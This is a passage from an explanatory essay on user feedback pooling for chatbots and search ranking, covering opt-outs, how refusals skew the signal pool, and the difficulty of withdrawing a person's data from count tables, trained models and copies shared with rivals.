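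People can refuse to contribute only if they know that they are contributing. Some ChatGPT users don't know that they can send feedback, and people are even less likely to notice that software is recording their clicks. Users who opt out of pooling also give up their influence on the results, but still get results shaped by other people's behaviour.

Refusals can make the pool less representative too. In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot users, 64% of signals favoured answer A, although only 35% of people did. If half the light users refused to let the company use their feedback, A's share of the signals would rise to 71%. Their individual choices would be reasonable on privacy grounds but would together make the chatbot worse for people like them. Users who want more influence would do better to coordinate what they share, as in the collective action Hardt and colleagues studied.

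Withdrawing feedback is simple if the system keeps it in a table of counts. Google could subtract a person's clicks from Navboost's counts, and after 13 months the clicks drop out anyway. A trained model doesn't store clicks separately. To remove one person's influence completely, the company would have to retrain the model without their data, or use a method that produces the same result. For most people, removing their data would change the model too little to notice. Strict differential privacy would keep the change small by design, but that would do little to satisfy someone who objects to contributing at all.

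Once Google has shared data with rivals, asking Google alone to delete it may not remove every copy. Making the data anonymous reduces the risk to privacy, because a rival that can't tell which clicks were Ana's can't expose her searches. But that rival also can't find her searches to delete them if she later changes her mind.
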